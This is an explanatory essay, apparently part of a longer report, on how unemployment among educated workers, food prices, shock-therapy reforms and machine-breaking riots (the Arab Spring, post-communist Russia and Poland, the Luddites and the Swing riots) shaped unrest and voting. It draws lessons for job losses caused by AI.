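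In Spain, a rich democracy, jobless graduates helped organize protests and then turned mainly to electoral politics. In 2011, when nearly half of young people in the labor force were out of work, a group called Youth Without a Future helped organize mass protests in city squares. Political scientists from a Madrid university founded a left-wing party, Podemos, in 2014. It won about a fifth of the vote the next year and joined the government in 2020. Frustrated graduates supplied leaders and organization, as Turchin would expect, but mainly for winning elections. Many others left the country. Unemployed graduates also joined the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt, where they could not win power through elections. Routine workers threatened by automation have tended to move right, unlike the graduates behind Podemos, so displaced professionals and displaced workers may not end up in the same movement.

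A few professionals who can't find suitable work turn to violence. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog found in a 2016 book that engineers were heavily overrepresented among violent Islamists from most Muslim countries, where many engineers couldn't find suitable work, but not among those from Saudi Arabia, where engineers found jobs easily. This supports the idea that blocked ambition contributes to violence. But engineers were also overrepresented among violent Islamists raised in the West, where their prospects were better, so Gambetta and Hertog thought personality mattered too. Only a tiny fraction of engineers became violent.

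Professionals can also seek legal protection for their work, which is safer than revolt. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025, with support from the state's association of social workers. In 2023 the company DoNotPay dropped a plan to have AI coach a defendant in traffic court after its founder said state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. Doctors, lawyers and therapists will probably try this first because they already have licenses and lobbyists, while most programmers, translators and marketers have no license to defend.

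Licensing also protects people already in a profession more than those trying to enter it. A senior lawyer can have AI draft the contracts that junior lawyers used to draft, then check and sign them herself. The law would protect her job without creating one for a new graduate, and hiring in occupations exposed to AI has fallen most among new graduates.

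## The Arab Spring: educated unemployment, food prices and the fall of regimes

The Arab Spring began in Tunisia, which had many unemployed graduates. On December 17, 2010, inspectors in the town of Sidi Bouzid confiscated the goods of a fruit vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, who then set himself on fire. Protests spread across the country, and President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali fled on January 14, 2011, after 23 years in power. Egypt's Hosni Mubarak resigned on February 11. Libyan rebels, helped by NATO air strikes, killed Muammar Qaddafi in October, and Yemen's Ali Abdullah Saleh gave up power early the next year. Bahrain's king crushed the protests against him, and Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, fought a civil war to stay in office.

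The Dublin Review of Books counts fourteen undemocratic Arab states, eight of which had only minor protests. Any explanation of the Arab Spring has to fit those eight as well as the six that had uprisings.

### Education without jobs

Campante and Chor (2012), in *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?*, blame the uprisings on a mismatch between schooling and work. Of the 20 countries where average schooling rose most between 1980 and 2010, eight belonged to the Arab League, including Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. Jobs there did not keep up with schooling. In 2010 about 23% of Tunisian graduates in the labor force were unemployed, compared with 13% of the whole labor force, and Egyptian graduates were roughly twice as likely to be unemployed as the country's workers in general. Graduates in most rich countries are less likely to be unemployed than other people. Bouazizi had no degree,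 but many Tunisians believed he did, and the rumor spread because so many people knew a graduate in his position.

Besides anger, Campante and Chor argue that skills learned at school are useful in politics as well as at work, so people give up less by protesting when the job market is bad. An unemployed engineer who spends a week demonstrating loses almost no income, while one with a good job loses a week's good pay. This should affect educated people most, because they would otherwise earn the most. It should hardly affect voting, which takes little time. The argument resembles the theory of elite overproduction, but it doesn't depend on competition for high office.

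Surveys from 40 countries in 2005–2007 fit this prediction. People with at least some secondary education were more willing to join lawful demonstrations in countries where schooling had risen a lot, but only if unemployment was also high. Voting showed no clear pattern. In a fuller analysis, *The People Want the Fall of the Regime*, Campante and Chor also found that rising education combined with a weak economy helped predict which countries would change leaders.

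That second result counts a lost election as a change of leader, so it is less informative about revolutions than it sounds. But elections may explain why so few countries with the same problem had uprisings. Outside the Middle East, Campante and Chor found 19 countries with large gains in schooling and high unemployment. Most were democracies, and 13 of the 19 changed leaders at least once between 2005 and 2009. In the Middle East only two of eight such countries did, and one was Iraq, which was emerging from foreign occupation. Campante and Chor suggest that elections elsewhere relieved discontent that kept building under Arab dictators.

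They also wrote that unrest in Kazakhstan, the only similarly undemocratic country among the 19, would not shock them. In January 2022, protests there over fuel prices turned into riots in which more than 200 people died, but the president stayed in power with the help of Russian-led troops. Their warning about China has so far proved less accurate. More than a fifth of young people in its urban labor force were unemployed in mid-2023, but no comparable uprising followed.

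The political scientists Mark Beissinger, Amaney Jamal and Kevin Mazur found from surveys that Egyptian protesters were disproportionately middle-aged and middle-class, rather than mainly jobless youths, while Tunisian protesters were younger and more varied. Campante and Chor's population figures also point to slightly older people. The share of adults aged 25 to 39 had grown considerably in every country that had a major uprising, whereas the share aged 15 to 24 had fallen in Tunisia.

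### Food prices

Schooling and unemployment change slowly, so they can't easily explain why the uprisings came in early 2011. In *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa and the Middle East*, Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam (2011) argue that high food prices triggered the uprisings. They compared the dates of riots with the United Nations' index of world food prices and found that riots clustered when the index was above 210, roughly double its level in 2002–2004. The index passed 210 in 2008, when more than 60 food riots broke out in 30 countries, and again around the end of 2010. On December 13, 2010, four days before Bouazizi set himself on fire, the researchers warned the U.S. government in a report that food prices could cause unrest.

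The warning was impressive, but the statistical evidence linking unrest to food prices is weaker for the Arab Spring than for food riots in general. In their more cautious test, Lagi and colleagues treated all the Arab uprisings as one event and put the chance that it coincided with high prices by accident at just under 6%. For a single event, that is the share of the time since 1990 in which prices were so high. Counting each country separately makes the chance look much smaller, but the uprisings were not independent. Egyptians had just watched Tunisians bring down a dictator, and each success made people elsewhere more willing to protest. The researchers also derived their price threshold from the same riots they used to test it.

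Unrest can also raise food prices, by closing ports and keeping farmers from their fields. Bellemare (2015), in *Rising food prices, food price volatility, and social unrest*, therefore used natural disasters as Miguel and colleagues used rainfall. He found that higher food prices increased unrest around the world between 1990 and 2011, while greater volatility did not. The estimate assumes that disasters affect unrest only through food prices, but a botched relief effort can provoke riots even when food prices don't change.

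A worldwide price also can't explain why Tunisia had a revolution and Jordan, which imports most of its grain, did not. An analysis from the Center for Climate & Security (2014) therefore replaced the global index with city food prices in 47 African countries. Sudden increases in these local prices made urban unrest more likely, which supports the link between food and riots but gives more weight to what each government does about prices. In January 2011, Algerians rioted over the price of sugar and cooking oil, and the riots ended soon after the government cut taxes on both.

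The index reached a new record in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. That July, protesters drove out the president of Sri Lanka, which had run out of foreign currency to pay for fuel, but no Arab government fell to an uprising that year. Food prices probably have more effect on when people protest than on whether a protest becomes a revolution.

### Growing incomes and falling satisfaction

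Official statistics gave little warning of the uprisings. Poverty was low and falling in most of the region, and a 2010 index of failed states placed Tunisia among the more stable countries, at 118th of 177. The World Bank's *Economic Indicators Failed to Predict Arab Uprisings* (2015) contrasts these figures with polls from the same years, which show life satisfaction falling steeply, especially among the middle class. In Egypt, people's average rating of their own lives fell from 5.5 out of 10 in 2007 to 4.6 in 2010, while income per person grew.

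Elena Ianchovichina, the World Bank economist who led this research, concluded that inequality wasn't the cause of the uprisings. Measured inequality was moderate and mostly not rising. The rich might have been hiding money, so the researchers also examined Arab deposits in tax havens. The World Bank's *Middle Class Frustration That Fueled the Arab Spring* (2015) reports that hidden wealth was unlikely to distort the figures much more than it did elsewhere.

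She blames the breakdown of a bargain in which Arab governments had for decades offered public jobs, free schools and cheap bread and fuel to people who stayed out of politics. By the 1990s governments could no longer afford to hire every graduate, and private firms created too few secure jobs. The best jobs often went to people with *wasta*, or connections. Subsidies continued, but they mattered much less to the middle class than to the poor. In Egypt, food subsidies were worth 15% of what the poorest fifth of people consumed and 7.4% of what the richest fifth did. Dissatisfaction was more widespread among the middle 40% of the population than among the bottom 40%.

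Arampatzi, Burger and colleagues (2018), in *Unhappy Development*, tested this account on 25,244 people whom Gallup interviewed in ten countries in 2009 and 2010. People who were dissatisfied with their standard of living rated their lives 1.24 points lower than similar people who were satisfied. Unemployed people rated theirs 0.34 points lower than employees did. Dissatisfaction with personal freedom made no clear difference once the researchers took living standards, jobs and corruption into account. People living under a dictator may not be frank about freedom, though, and 42% of respondents in a later survey named civil and political freedoms among the three main reasons for the uprisings. About 64% named corruption, and about the same share named the economy.

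The level of life satisfaction was a poor guide to where governments would fall, and the change in it was more informative. Moroccans rated their lives at 4.97 on average, lower than Tunisians at 5.17, but kept their king. Between 2009 and 2010, the average rating fell by 0.56 points across Tunisia, Egypt, Syria and Yemen, about twice the fall across all ten countries. A government watching these polls might have seen trouble coming. Yet Assad did not fall in 2011, although Syrians were as unhappy as Egyptians.

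### Armies, oil and handouts

Barany's *The Role of the Military* (2011) argues that no revolution can succeed unless the army supports it or at least stands aside. He compared the six countries with the most bloodshed and found that every ruler had ordered his forces to suppress the protests, but the soldiers obeyed in only some of them.

Tunisia's army was small and poorly funded, and Ben Ali relied on a much larger police force. Its officers got little from his rule and despised his family's corruption. According to Barany, the army chief, Rachid Ammar, refused to help the police and placed his men between them and the protesters. (Later accounts dispute exactly what Ben Ali ordered.)

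Egypt's generals had far more to lose. The army owned farms, factories and tourist businesses, and received $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. For two and a half weeks it avoided committing to either side, letting the crowds stay in Cairo's Tahrir Square while some units detained and abused protesters. The generals then removed President Mubarak, and the army kept its businesses and its power. They disliked his son and likely successor, Gamal, whose business allies were getting rich from economic reforms, and they resented the growing power of the police. They also had reason to doubt that conscripts would shoot people so much like their own families.

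Soldiers in Bahrain and Syria had stronger reasons to fight for the ruler. Bahrain's army is Sunni and protects a Sunni royal family in a mostly Shia country, and about 1,000 Saudi troops came to help. The Assads belong to Syria's Alawite minority, roughly a tenth of the population, which supplied most senior officers. These officers could expect to lose their careers and perhaps their lives if Assad fell. Many Sunni conscripts deserted, but the best-armed units stayed loyal.

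The political scientists Jason Brownlee, Tarek Masoud and Andrew Reynolds argue in Good Authority's *Why the modest harvest of the Arab Spring* that rulers survived domestic uprisings if they had large oil revenues or had inherited power, which they take as a sign that the security forces were loyal to the family. The rulers of Tunisia, Egypt and Yemen met neither condition. Syria's Assad and Bahrain's king had both inherited power. Libya had oil, but Qaddafi was losing to NATO as well as to Libyans. The rule fits well, but the three political scientists worked it out after the event from a handful of countries.

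Oil money also let governments act before protests grew. In February and March 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, public pay and jobs, including 60,000 new posts in the Interior Ministry. Jordan has almost no oil, but its king raised public pay and replaced his prime minister, and the Gulf monarchies promised him billions of dollars in aid. Few Jordanian protesters had asked him to abdicate, so the money may have done little to keep him in power.

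Handouts worked badly once crowds were demanding that the ruler leave. Ben Ali promised 300,000 jobs four days before he fled. Saleh cut taxes, raised food subsidies and promised not to extend his rule, but the demonstrations continued. A ruler who survived could take such offers back, which is the weakness Acemoglu describes. Even Bahrain's king, who gave each family about $2,650 just before the protests began, eventually used force.

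### What followed

Egyptians elected Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, as president in 2012. The army overthrew him a year later, and in August 2013 security forces killed more than 800 of his supporters in a single day in Cairo. The Crown Center for Middle East Studies attributes the return of military rule partly to support from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Libya and Yemen fell into civil war. In Syria, the war killed more than half a million people before rebels took Damascus in December 2024, after an offensive that lasted less than two weeks. By then President Assad's soldiers were badly paid and demoralized, his foreign allies were busy elsewhere, and much of the army went home.

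Tunisia came closest to success. It adopted a democratic constitution in 2014 and held several free elections, but the economy stagnated and graduates still couldn't find work. After ten years of weak governments, Tunisians had lost much of their goodwill toward the system that gave them the right to remove their leaders. In July 2021 President Kais Saied, who had been elected in a landslide, dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament, and crowds celebrated in the streets. He then ruled by decree and gave himself much greater powers in a new constitution. In 2024 he won reelection with about 90% of the vote, on turnout below 30%, after the authorities had jailed or barred most of his serious rivals.

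### Educated job losses in rich democracies

Campante and Chor's argument about protest applies to AI almost unchanged. If AI reduces what lawyers or programmers can earn from their skills, they give up less income by using those skills in politics. Arab schooling rose faster than the demand for educated workers. AI could instead reduce that demand while schooling stays the same, but the gap between expectations and jobs would be similar. The experience of Egypt's middle class also suggests that help designed for the poor may do little to calm professionals who have lost their careers.

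National income would be an equally poor warning sign in an AI boom, and unemployment figures would not count professionals who took worse jobs. Frequent polls on how people rate their lives and standard of living, broken down by education, would probably show trouble sooner.

Other parts of the Arab experience apply less well to rich democracies. Americans spend about 11% of their disposable income on food, while Egyptians spend closer to 40%, so a rise in grain prices is much less likely to bring desperate Americans into the streets. Rich democracies also have older populations, and a laid-off 45-year-old with a mortgage and savings has more to lose from a riot than a 25-year-old living with his parents. Most importantly, their citizens can vote a government out without needing soldiers to change sides. Tunisia's democratic constitution was only seven years old when Saied suspended parliament,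 and the country was poorer than any in which Przeworski and Limongi found democracy to be safe.

People may also blame different institutions. The Egyptian state had guaranteed graduates a job since the 1960s, so those who waited years for one knew the state had broken its promise. An American graduate who can't find work after four years of tuition may blame her university, the employers who stopped hiring, or the companies selling AI, none of which she can vote out.

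## Shock therapy after communism and its political consequences

Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up two years later. Their successors had to turn planned economies into market economies, and many did so during recessions deeper than the Great Depression. Eastern Europe still had few revolts in the 1990s, which suggests that fast economic change is not enough to cause them.

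Shock therapy was the fastest way to move from communism to a market economy. A government freed most prices at once, cut subsidies and other spending to stop inflation, opened its borders to imports, and sold or gave away state firms as quickly as it could. Poland began on January 1, 1990 and Russia on January 2, 1992, both with advice from the American economist Jeffrey Sachs. Neither country carried out the program completely. Poland freed most prices overnight but took years to privatize its large firms, while Russia privatized fast but kept energy prices low and went on printing money for failing factories.

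### Why reformers hurried

Przeworski (1991), in *The political dynamics of economic reform*, argued that market reforms had to make people poorer before they could make them richer. Prices jump when the government stops controlling them, and weak firms close before new ones open. He compared the process to crossing a valley to reach higher hills. Incomes first fall and then rise, tracing a J on a graph, which is the opposite of the pattern Davies saw before revolutions. Przeworski worried that voters would reject the reforms before incomes recovered, and that a country would then lose its reforms, its democracy or both.

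Faster reform cuts incomes more at first but restores them sooner. Suppose a radical reform cuts average income from 100 to 80 in the first year and then adds 6 a year, while a gradual one cuts it to 90 and then adds 2 a year. The radical reform leaves people poorer than before through the fourth year but better off in the fifth, when income under the gradual reform is still only 98. A government would prefer the gradual reform if it faced an election in the second year and the radical one if it faced an election in the fifth.

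Reformers had other reasons to hurry. Leszek Balcerowicz, Poland's finance minister, thought that people would accept sacrifices only for a short time after the old regime fell. The losers were also likely to organize better than the winners, since a miner whose pit is closing knows exactly what he stands to lose, while stable prices help everyone a little. Many advisers therefore wanted to shield governments from the losers until enough people had benefited from the reforms to defend them. Anatoly Chubais, who ran Russia's privatization, moved quickly so that a future communist government couldn't take the factories back.

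### Russia's collapse and the dispute over deaths

Russian prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, which wiped out most people's savings. Beissinger and Sasse report in *An End to “Patience”?* that output fell by 37% in the three years after 1991. Many firms paid their workers months late. According to Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller, deaths rose by 40% between 1990 and 1994, and male life expectancy fell from 64.2 years to 57.6.

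*Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (Stuckler, King and McKee, 2009) attributes some of these deaths to privatization. It counts a country as a mass privatizer if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms within two years, using vouchers and giveaways to insiders. Between 1989 and 2002, such programs were associated with a 12.8% rise in the death rate of working-age men, after adjusting for changes in income, prices and trade. The association was not statistically significant in countries where more than 45% of people belonged to a social organization, such as a church or a union.

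The link between mass privatization and higher mortality did not hold up well. Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?*, pointed out that it appeared only in the former Soviet Union. There, the link weakened substantially when they made any one of three changes: correcting the coding of which countries had mass privatization, allowing a year or two for it to affect deaths, or adjusting for each country's long-term trend. Any two of these changes eliminated the link. They also compared Russian regions and again found no sign that privatization had raised mortality, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In an objection reported by the broadcaster RFE/RL, the economist Christopher Gerry noted that Russia's program ran from December 1992 to June 1994, so it can't explain the deaths of 1992 and could have had only a weak effect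 in 1993, when male life expectancy fell most.

Azarova, Irdam and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns*, designed a better test, comparing 20 Russian towns that each depended on one large company. In the ten "fast" towns, the state had given up at least 90% of the company's shares within two years, and in the ten "slow" towns, less than half. The two groups had similar pollution, health care and death rates before the reforms. Interviewers asked almost 14,000 residents about the lives and deaths of their parents, siblings and partners. Between 1992 and 1998, working-age men died at a rate 13% higher in the fast towns than in the slow ones (margin of error 1% to 26%). No such gap had existed between 1985 and 1991. The gap for women was about as large, but too few women had died for it to be statistically significant.

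Two Russian critics, Vlassov and Vishnevsky, replied in *Privatisation and mortality in Russia* (2017) that healthy young families may have moved away from the towns that privatized quickly. Some companies also privatized late because the government had at first forbidden it, and their towns may have kept privileges such as better supplies of goods. Even if Azarova and colleagues are right, a 13% gap between towns accounts for only a small part of the national crisis, unless slow privatization also raised death rates. Figures in *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region* (2026) imply that the premature death rate of Russian men rose by 68% between 1990 and 1994.

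Alcohol probably explains more. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, restricted alcohol sales from 1985, and life expectancy rose quickly. The campaign soon lapsed, and after 1991 the new government abandoned most controls, so vodka became cheap and easy to buy. Danilova, Shkolnikov and colleagues (2020), in *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017*, compared yearly changes in male life expectancy with changes in deaths from alcohol poisoning. The correlation between 1984 and 2003 was −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Alcohol poisoning caused under 2% of deaths, so they treat it as a measure of how many people were drinking dangerously. In *The Gorbachev anti-alcohol campaign and Russia's mortality crisis*, Bhattacharya and two co-authors attribute a large share of the crisis to the end of the campaign.

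The reforms may still be to blame, because people who lose their jobs and savings may drink more. But Poland and the Czech Republic also reformed fast, and *Between ‘Pioneers’ of the Cardiovascular Revolution and Its ‘Late Followers’* describes a fairly steady fall in mortality in both during the 1990s. Hungary lost an even larger share of its industrial jobs than Russia did. *Deindustrialisation and the post-socialist mortality crisis* (Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues, 2023) links such losses to male deaths in both countries, but Hungary's social and economic policies seem to have limited the damage, while the Russian state was unable to do the same.

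### From the shelling of parliament to Vladimir Putin

Russians tolerated the reforms at first. In a referendum in April 1993, after a year of ruinous inflation, 53% of voters approved of President Boris Yeltsin's economic policy. Parliament, however, had fought him for months over the reforms and over which of them held supreme power, which the much-amended Soviet-era constitution didn't settle.

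On September 21 Yeltsin dissolved parliament, which he had no legal power to do, and parliament named his vice president as president. Parliament's supporters attacked Moscow's city hall and the television center on October 3. The next day army tanks shelled the parliament building. The official death toll was 147. This was a legitimacy crisis among politicians, because neither side accepted the rules by which the other held office, and most Russians stayed out of it.

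The backlash from voters came in December 1993, when the party of the nationalist Vladimir Zhirinovsky won 23% of the party-list vote, more than any other party. Two years later the Communists came first with 22%. Yeltsin's support was in single digits in some polls at the start of 1996, but he won reelection that July, beating the Communist leader Gennady Zyuganov by 54% to 40%. Businessmen who had acquired state oil and metals companies cheaply paid for much of his campaign, and the main television channels supported him. Between the two rounds, Yeltsin gave a senior security post to Alexander Lebed, a general who had come third by promising order.

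Russians still wanted order after their fear of communism had faded. In 1998 the Russian government defaulted on its debts, and the ruble lost about two-thirds of its value within weeks. Vladimir Putin won the presidency in 2000 after launching a war in Chechnya and promising to restore the state. Pew Research Center found that the share of Russians who would rather rely on a strong leader than on a democratic government rose from 39% in 1991 to 70% in 2002. By then rising oil prices were helping to pay wages on time, and Putin got credit for some of the resulting order. He used the great power that Yeltsin's constitution gave the president to weaken elections, while keeping most of the economy in private hands. The damage to democracy therefore came from the presidency, not from the losers of reform voting to bring back communism.

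### Backlash at the ballot box in Poland and Hungary

Polish output fell by nearly a fifth in two years, and unemployment rose from almost nothing to about 16% by the end of 1993. In September 1993 the former communists and their peasant allies won two-thirds of the seats in parliament with only 36% of the vote, because the right had split into parties too small to win seats. Two years later Aleksander Kwaśniewski, a former communist minister, defeated Lech Wałęsa, the former Solidarity leader, for the presidency. Hungary had reformed more gradually, but its former communists also returned, winning a majority of seats in 1994.

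The returning parties left the reforms in place. In *Winners Take All*, the political scientist Joel Hellman (1998) examined six countries where voters had thrown out reform governments, using World Bank scores for how far each had freed its economy. By 1994 the scores had fallen only twice, both times slightly. Some of the elections were still recent then, but Hungary's Socialists went on to impose harsh spending cuts in 1995, and Poland's former communists helped take the country into NATO. Contrary to Przeworski's fears, voters in both countries could punish the reformers without endangering the reforms or democracy, and losing politicians handed over power.

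This success was less permanent than it seemed at the time. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz government weakened Hungary's courts and independent press after 2010, and Poland's Law and Justice party did similar damage to the courts after 2015. Both parties attacked the deals made early in the transition. But they did this damage some twenty years after those deals, and after a financial crisis, so it is hard to say how much of it was a delayed reaction to the 1990s.

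### More patience than protest

The political economist Béla Greskovits (1998), in *The Political Economy of Protest and Patience*, asked why Eastern Europeans protested less than Latin Americans had during their economic crisis a decade earlier. He pointed to differences in social structure, institutions and culture. Eastern Europe had less extreme inequality and fewer poor people crowded into big-city slums, for example, and its voters could remove a government without rioting. Politicians also worked to keep people quiet. Greskovits and Bohle (2012), in *The Political Economy of Protest and Patience in East-Central Europe*, describe how some relied on welfare spending, while others appealed to the national identity that people had just regained. (The later section on compensation asks whether such spending works elsewhere.)

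There were exceptions. Polish workers struck often, and Russian miners blocked railways in 1998 over unpaid wages. Protest also sometimes came later. In 1992, when Latvia's economy shrank by 32%, Beissinger and Sasse found only three major demonstrations over economic conditions, with 3,600 participants in total. In 2009, during a milder slump, there were thirteen, with more than 50,000 participants, and some turned violent. They think that growth and membership in the European Union had led Latvians to expect rising living standards, much as Davies's theory would predict. Estonia had the same history and a similar slump, but Estonians hardly protested, which Beissinger and Sasse explain partly by differences in trust in government. Latvians in 1992 had just won independence from Moscow and may have seen hardship as a necessary part of it. People who lose work to AI are unlikely to feel that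 they are gaining anything comparable.

### The winners who blocked reform

Hellman found that the most effective opponents of further reform were people who had already gained from earlier reforms. When a government frees foreign trade but keeps the domestic price of oil low, a manager can buy a barrel at home for $5 and sell it abroad for $20. Banks can borrow cheap state credit meant for factories and lend it out at high interest. These managers and bankers favor reform until it gives them such an opportunity, then oppose further steps that would end their profits, such as freeing the oil price. They are few and rich, and can spend much more on lobbying than the pensioners who bear the cost.

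If he is right, countries that stopped halfway should have done worse than both those that went further and those that barely started. His averages fit:

| How far reform had gone | Fall in output, 1989 to 1994 | Rise in income inequality, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced (such as Poland and Hungary) | 19% | 18% |
| Upper intermediate (such as Bulgaria) | 35% | 43% |
| Lower intermediate (such as Russia) | 43% | 53% |
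| Slow (such as Belarus) | 28% | 30% |

The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, doubled in Russia. Governments that voters could easily remove reformed more, which is the opposite of what advisers who wanted to shield governments from voters had expected. By the end of 1995, the advanced reformers had changed their chief executive more than three times on average, while the slow ones averaged no more than one change.

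Hellman doesn't claim to have proved cause and effect, and the advanced reformers had advantages that would have helped them whatever policies they chose. They were closer to Western Europe, had spent less time under communism and could hope to join the European Union. His account of how winners behave is more convincing than the averages, because it explains why Russia's new tycoons supported Yeltsin but resisted fair auctions and strict tax collection. AI could create similar winners. Companies that profit early from unclear rules on copyright, liability or taxes would have good reason to support the spread of AI but oppose clearer rules.

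### China's layoffs and the question of speed

China freed its economy over two decades and postponed the most painful step, closing or selling thousands of state firms, until the late 1990s. By the government's own count, about 28 million of these firms' workers lost their jobs between 1998 and 2003. The shock was on the scale of Russia's and caused unrest. In the spring of 2002, tens of thousands of laid-off oil workers protested in Daqing, and workers in Liaoyang marched against corrupt officials. The police jailed the leaders in Liaoyang, and local governments paid some of the money owed. Most protesters blamed their managers or city officials, and the protests never merged into a national movement.

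By then China had private firms and export factories that were hiring, though they often preferred young migrants to laid-off workers in their forties. Many of those who lost their jobs stayed on their firm's books for up to three years and received a small allowance. Gradual reform had also caused political trouble. For years goods were cheaper inside the state plan than outside it, so well-connected officials could buy at the plan price and sell at the market price, just as in Hellman's account. Anger at this profiteering helped bring people into the streets in 1989.

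The speed of reform explains less of the contrast between China and Russia than critics of shock therapy suggest. Poland reformed quickly and regained its 1989 output by about 1996, sooner than any other country in the region. Ukraine reformed slowly, and its output fell by 55% in the three years after 1991, according to Beissinger and Sasse. Starting conditions mattered more. About 70% of Chinese workers were farmers in 1978, so new factories could hire them without any old factory closing. Most Russian workers already had jobs in state industry or services, and much of that industry made weapons and machines that nobody would buy at market prices.

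The collapse of the state probably mattered most. In 1991 the Soviet Union split into fifteen countries, whose factories lost suppliers and customers across the new borders, and the Russian government struggled to collect taxes or enforce contracts. China's Communist Party kept control of the police, the banks and local officials throughout its reforms. The Soviet republics had both the worst starting conditions and the weakest states, so nobody can separate the two effects cleanly. Still, the comparison suggests that a rich democracy could survive very fast economic change from AI if it could still raise taxes, pay pensions and keep order.

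### Lasting distrust

Opinions of the new system still differ between countries. In 2019, Pew Research Center found that 85% of Poles approved of the change to a market economy, compared with 70% of Hungarians and 38% of Russians. Approval of the change to multiparty elections was 85% in Poland and 43% in Russia. These answers partly reflect what happened after the reforms. Poland has grown richer in most years since 1992, and Russians had heard two decades of official criticism of the 1990s.

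The economist Irina Denisova and three colleagues analyzed a 2006 survey of 28,000 people in 28 post-communist countries. They found overwhelming support for revising privatization in some way, for instance by making the owners of privatized firms pay more, but most people wanted the firms to stay in private hands. Those who had suffered hardship during the transition were more likely to want a revision, mainly because they thought the owners had acquired the firms unfairly.

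## Machine breaking and anti-technology violence, from the Luddites to attacks on AI

Most people hurt by shock therapy endured it or voted against it. Some English textile workers in the 1810s broke machines. They had fewer options, because hardly any textile workers could vote and Parliament had outlawed trade unions.

### The Luddites

The attacks began in March 1811 in villages around Nottingham, where framework knitters made stockings on hand-powered frames that they usually rented. Over the next year they smashed about 1,000 frames. They signed threatening letters with the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. In 1812 the movement spread north. Yorkshire's croppers, skilled men who trimmed woolen cloth with hand shears, attacked the shearing frames that were replacing them. In Lancashire, crowds attacked mills that used steam-powered looms.

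The knitters did not object to the stocking frame itself, which was more than 200 years old, even though "Luddite" now means somebody who dislikes technology. They objected to employers who used it to make shoddy goods, hired untrained workers or paid less than the customary rate, and they often left other employers' frames alone. The croppers did want to get rid of a machine. They had spent years asking Parliament to enforce an old law against gig mills, which mechanized another part of their work, but Parliament repealed the law in 1809.

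In 1952 the historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters scattered across hundreds of villages couldn't easily organize a strike, and employers could always find someone hungry enough to replace a striker. Breaking the frames stopped work even when replacements were available. Hobsbawm pointed out that English miners had wrecked pit equipment during wage disputes in the 18th century, although they didn't object to the equipment itself. The tactic had some success in Nottinghamshire, where a number of employers raised pay. The knitters also tried lawful means, but their bill to regulate the trade passed the House of Commons in 1812 and failed in the House of Lords.

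The war with Napoleon had also closed export markets, and bad harvests had made bread expensive, so many of these workers would have been desperate in 1812 even without the shearing frame.

In response, Parliament made frame breaking punishable by death, and the army sent some 12,000 troops to the affected counties. Hobsbawm noted that this was more than Wellington had taken to fight the French in Portugal in 1808. In April 1812 the defenders of a Yorkshire mill fatally shot two attackers, and later that month croppers murdered William Horsfall, who owned another mill. The authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January. The last big raid came in 1816, when men destroyed the lace machines in John Heathcoat's factory at Loughborough. Several of them were later hanged, and Heathcoat moved his business to Devon.

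### The Swing riots and the vote

Farm laborers had more success. Until about 1800 they spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain out of the stalks by hand. Threshing machines then began to take over the work. In the autumn and winter of 1830, laborers across southern and eastern England broke the machines, burned haystacks and demanded higher wages, often in letters signed "Captain Swing". There were nearly 3,000 incidents, but the rioters killed nobody. The courts had 19 of them hanged and sent about 500 to Australia.

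The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tested in 2020 whether the machines had caused the riots. They used newspaper advertisements for farm sales to identify parishes with threshing machines. About 26% of parishes with a machine had a riot, compared with about 14% of the others. Since farmers may have bought machines in places that were already troubled, Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by how well their soil suited wheat. Early machines worked best on wheat, so farmers with suitable soil had more reason to buy one, whatever the mood of their laborers. They still found a link between machines and riots. It was weaker where laborers could find other work and stronger where enclosure, the fencing-off of common land, had made them poorer. The soil test is imperfect because wheat-growing areas also offered little other winter work, which could have caused riots by itself.

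The riots may also have helped bring about electoral reform. In a 2015 paper, Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the Swing riots within ten kilometers of each of 244 English constituencies and found that pro-reform candidates did better in the 1831 election where there had been more riots nearby. The voters were mostly men of property, so the most likely explanation is that seeing the violence made them afraid of something worse. The new Parliament passed the Great Reform Act in 1832.

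This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites share power when they fear revolution, but the rioters gained little from the reform. The act gave the vote to middle-class householders but not to farm laborers. Two years later, the reformed Parliament made it much harder for the poor to get relief. The riots were also just one of several pressures for reform, and the government had introduced its bill before the 1831 election.

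### Whether machine breaking delayed the machines

The Luddites hardly delayed the machines they attacked. According to figures cited by the historian E. P. Thompson, the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. By then about a third of the croppers had no work, and many of the rest had only part-time work.

Threshing machines, however, became rare in much of southern England after 1830 and stayed rare for years. Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in their 1969 history of the riots that the farm laborers had been the most successful machine breakers. Farmers gave in easily because the machines were worth little to them, since labor was cheap and they paid local taxes to support laborers who had no winter work. Some magistrates advised farmers to put the machines away.

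In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Carl Benedikt Frey argues that the fate of machines that replaced workers depended mainly on which side the government took. For centuries, European governments often blocked these machines because rulers gained little from them and had reason to fear unemployed craftsmen. Britain's government changed sides in the eighteenth century because merchants and manufacturers had become influential in Parliament and ministers worried that foreign rivals would overtake British industry. Workers resisted about as hard as before, but the government now used the army against them.

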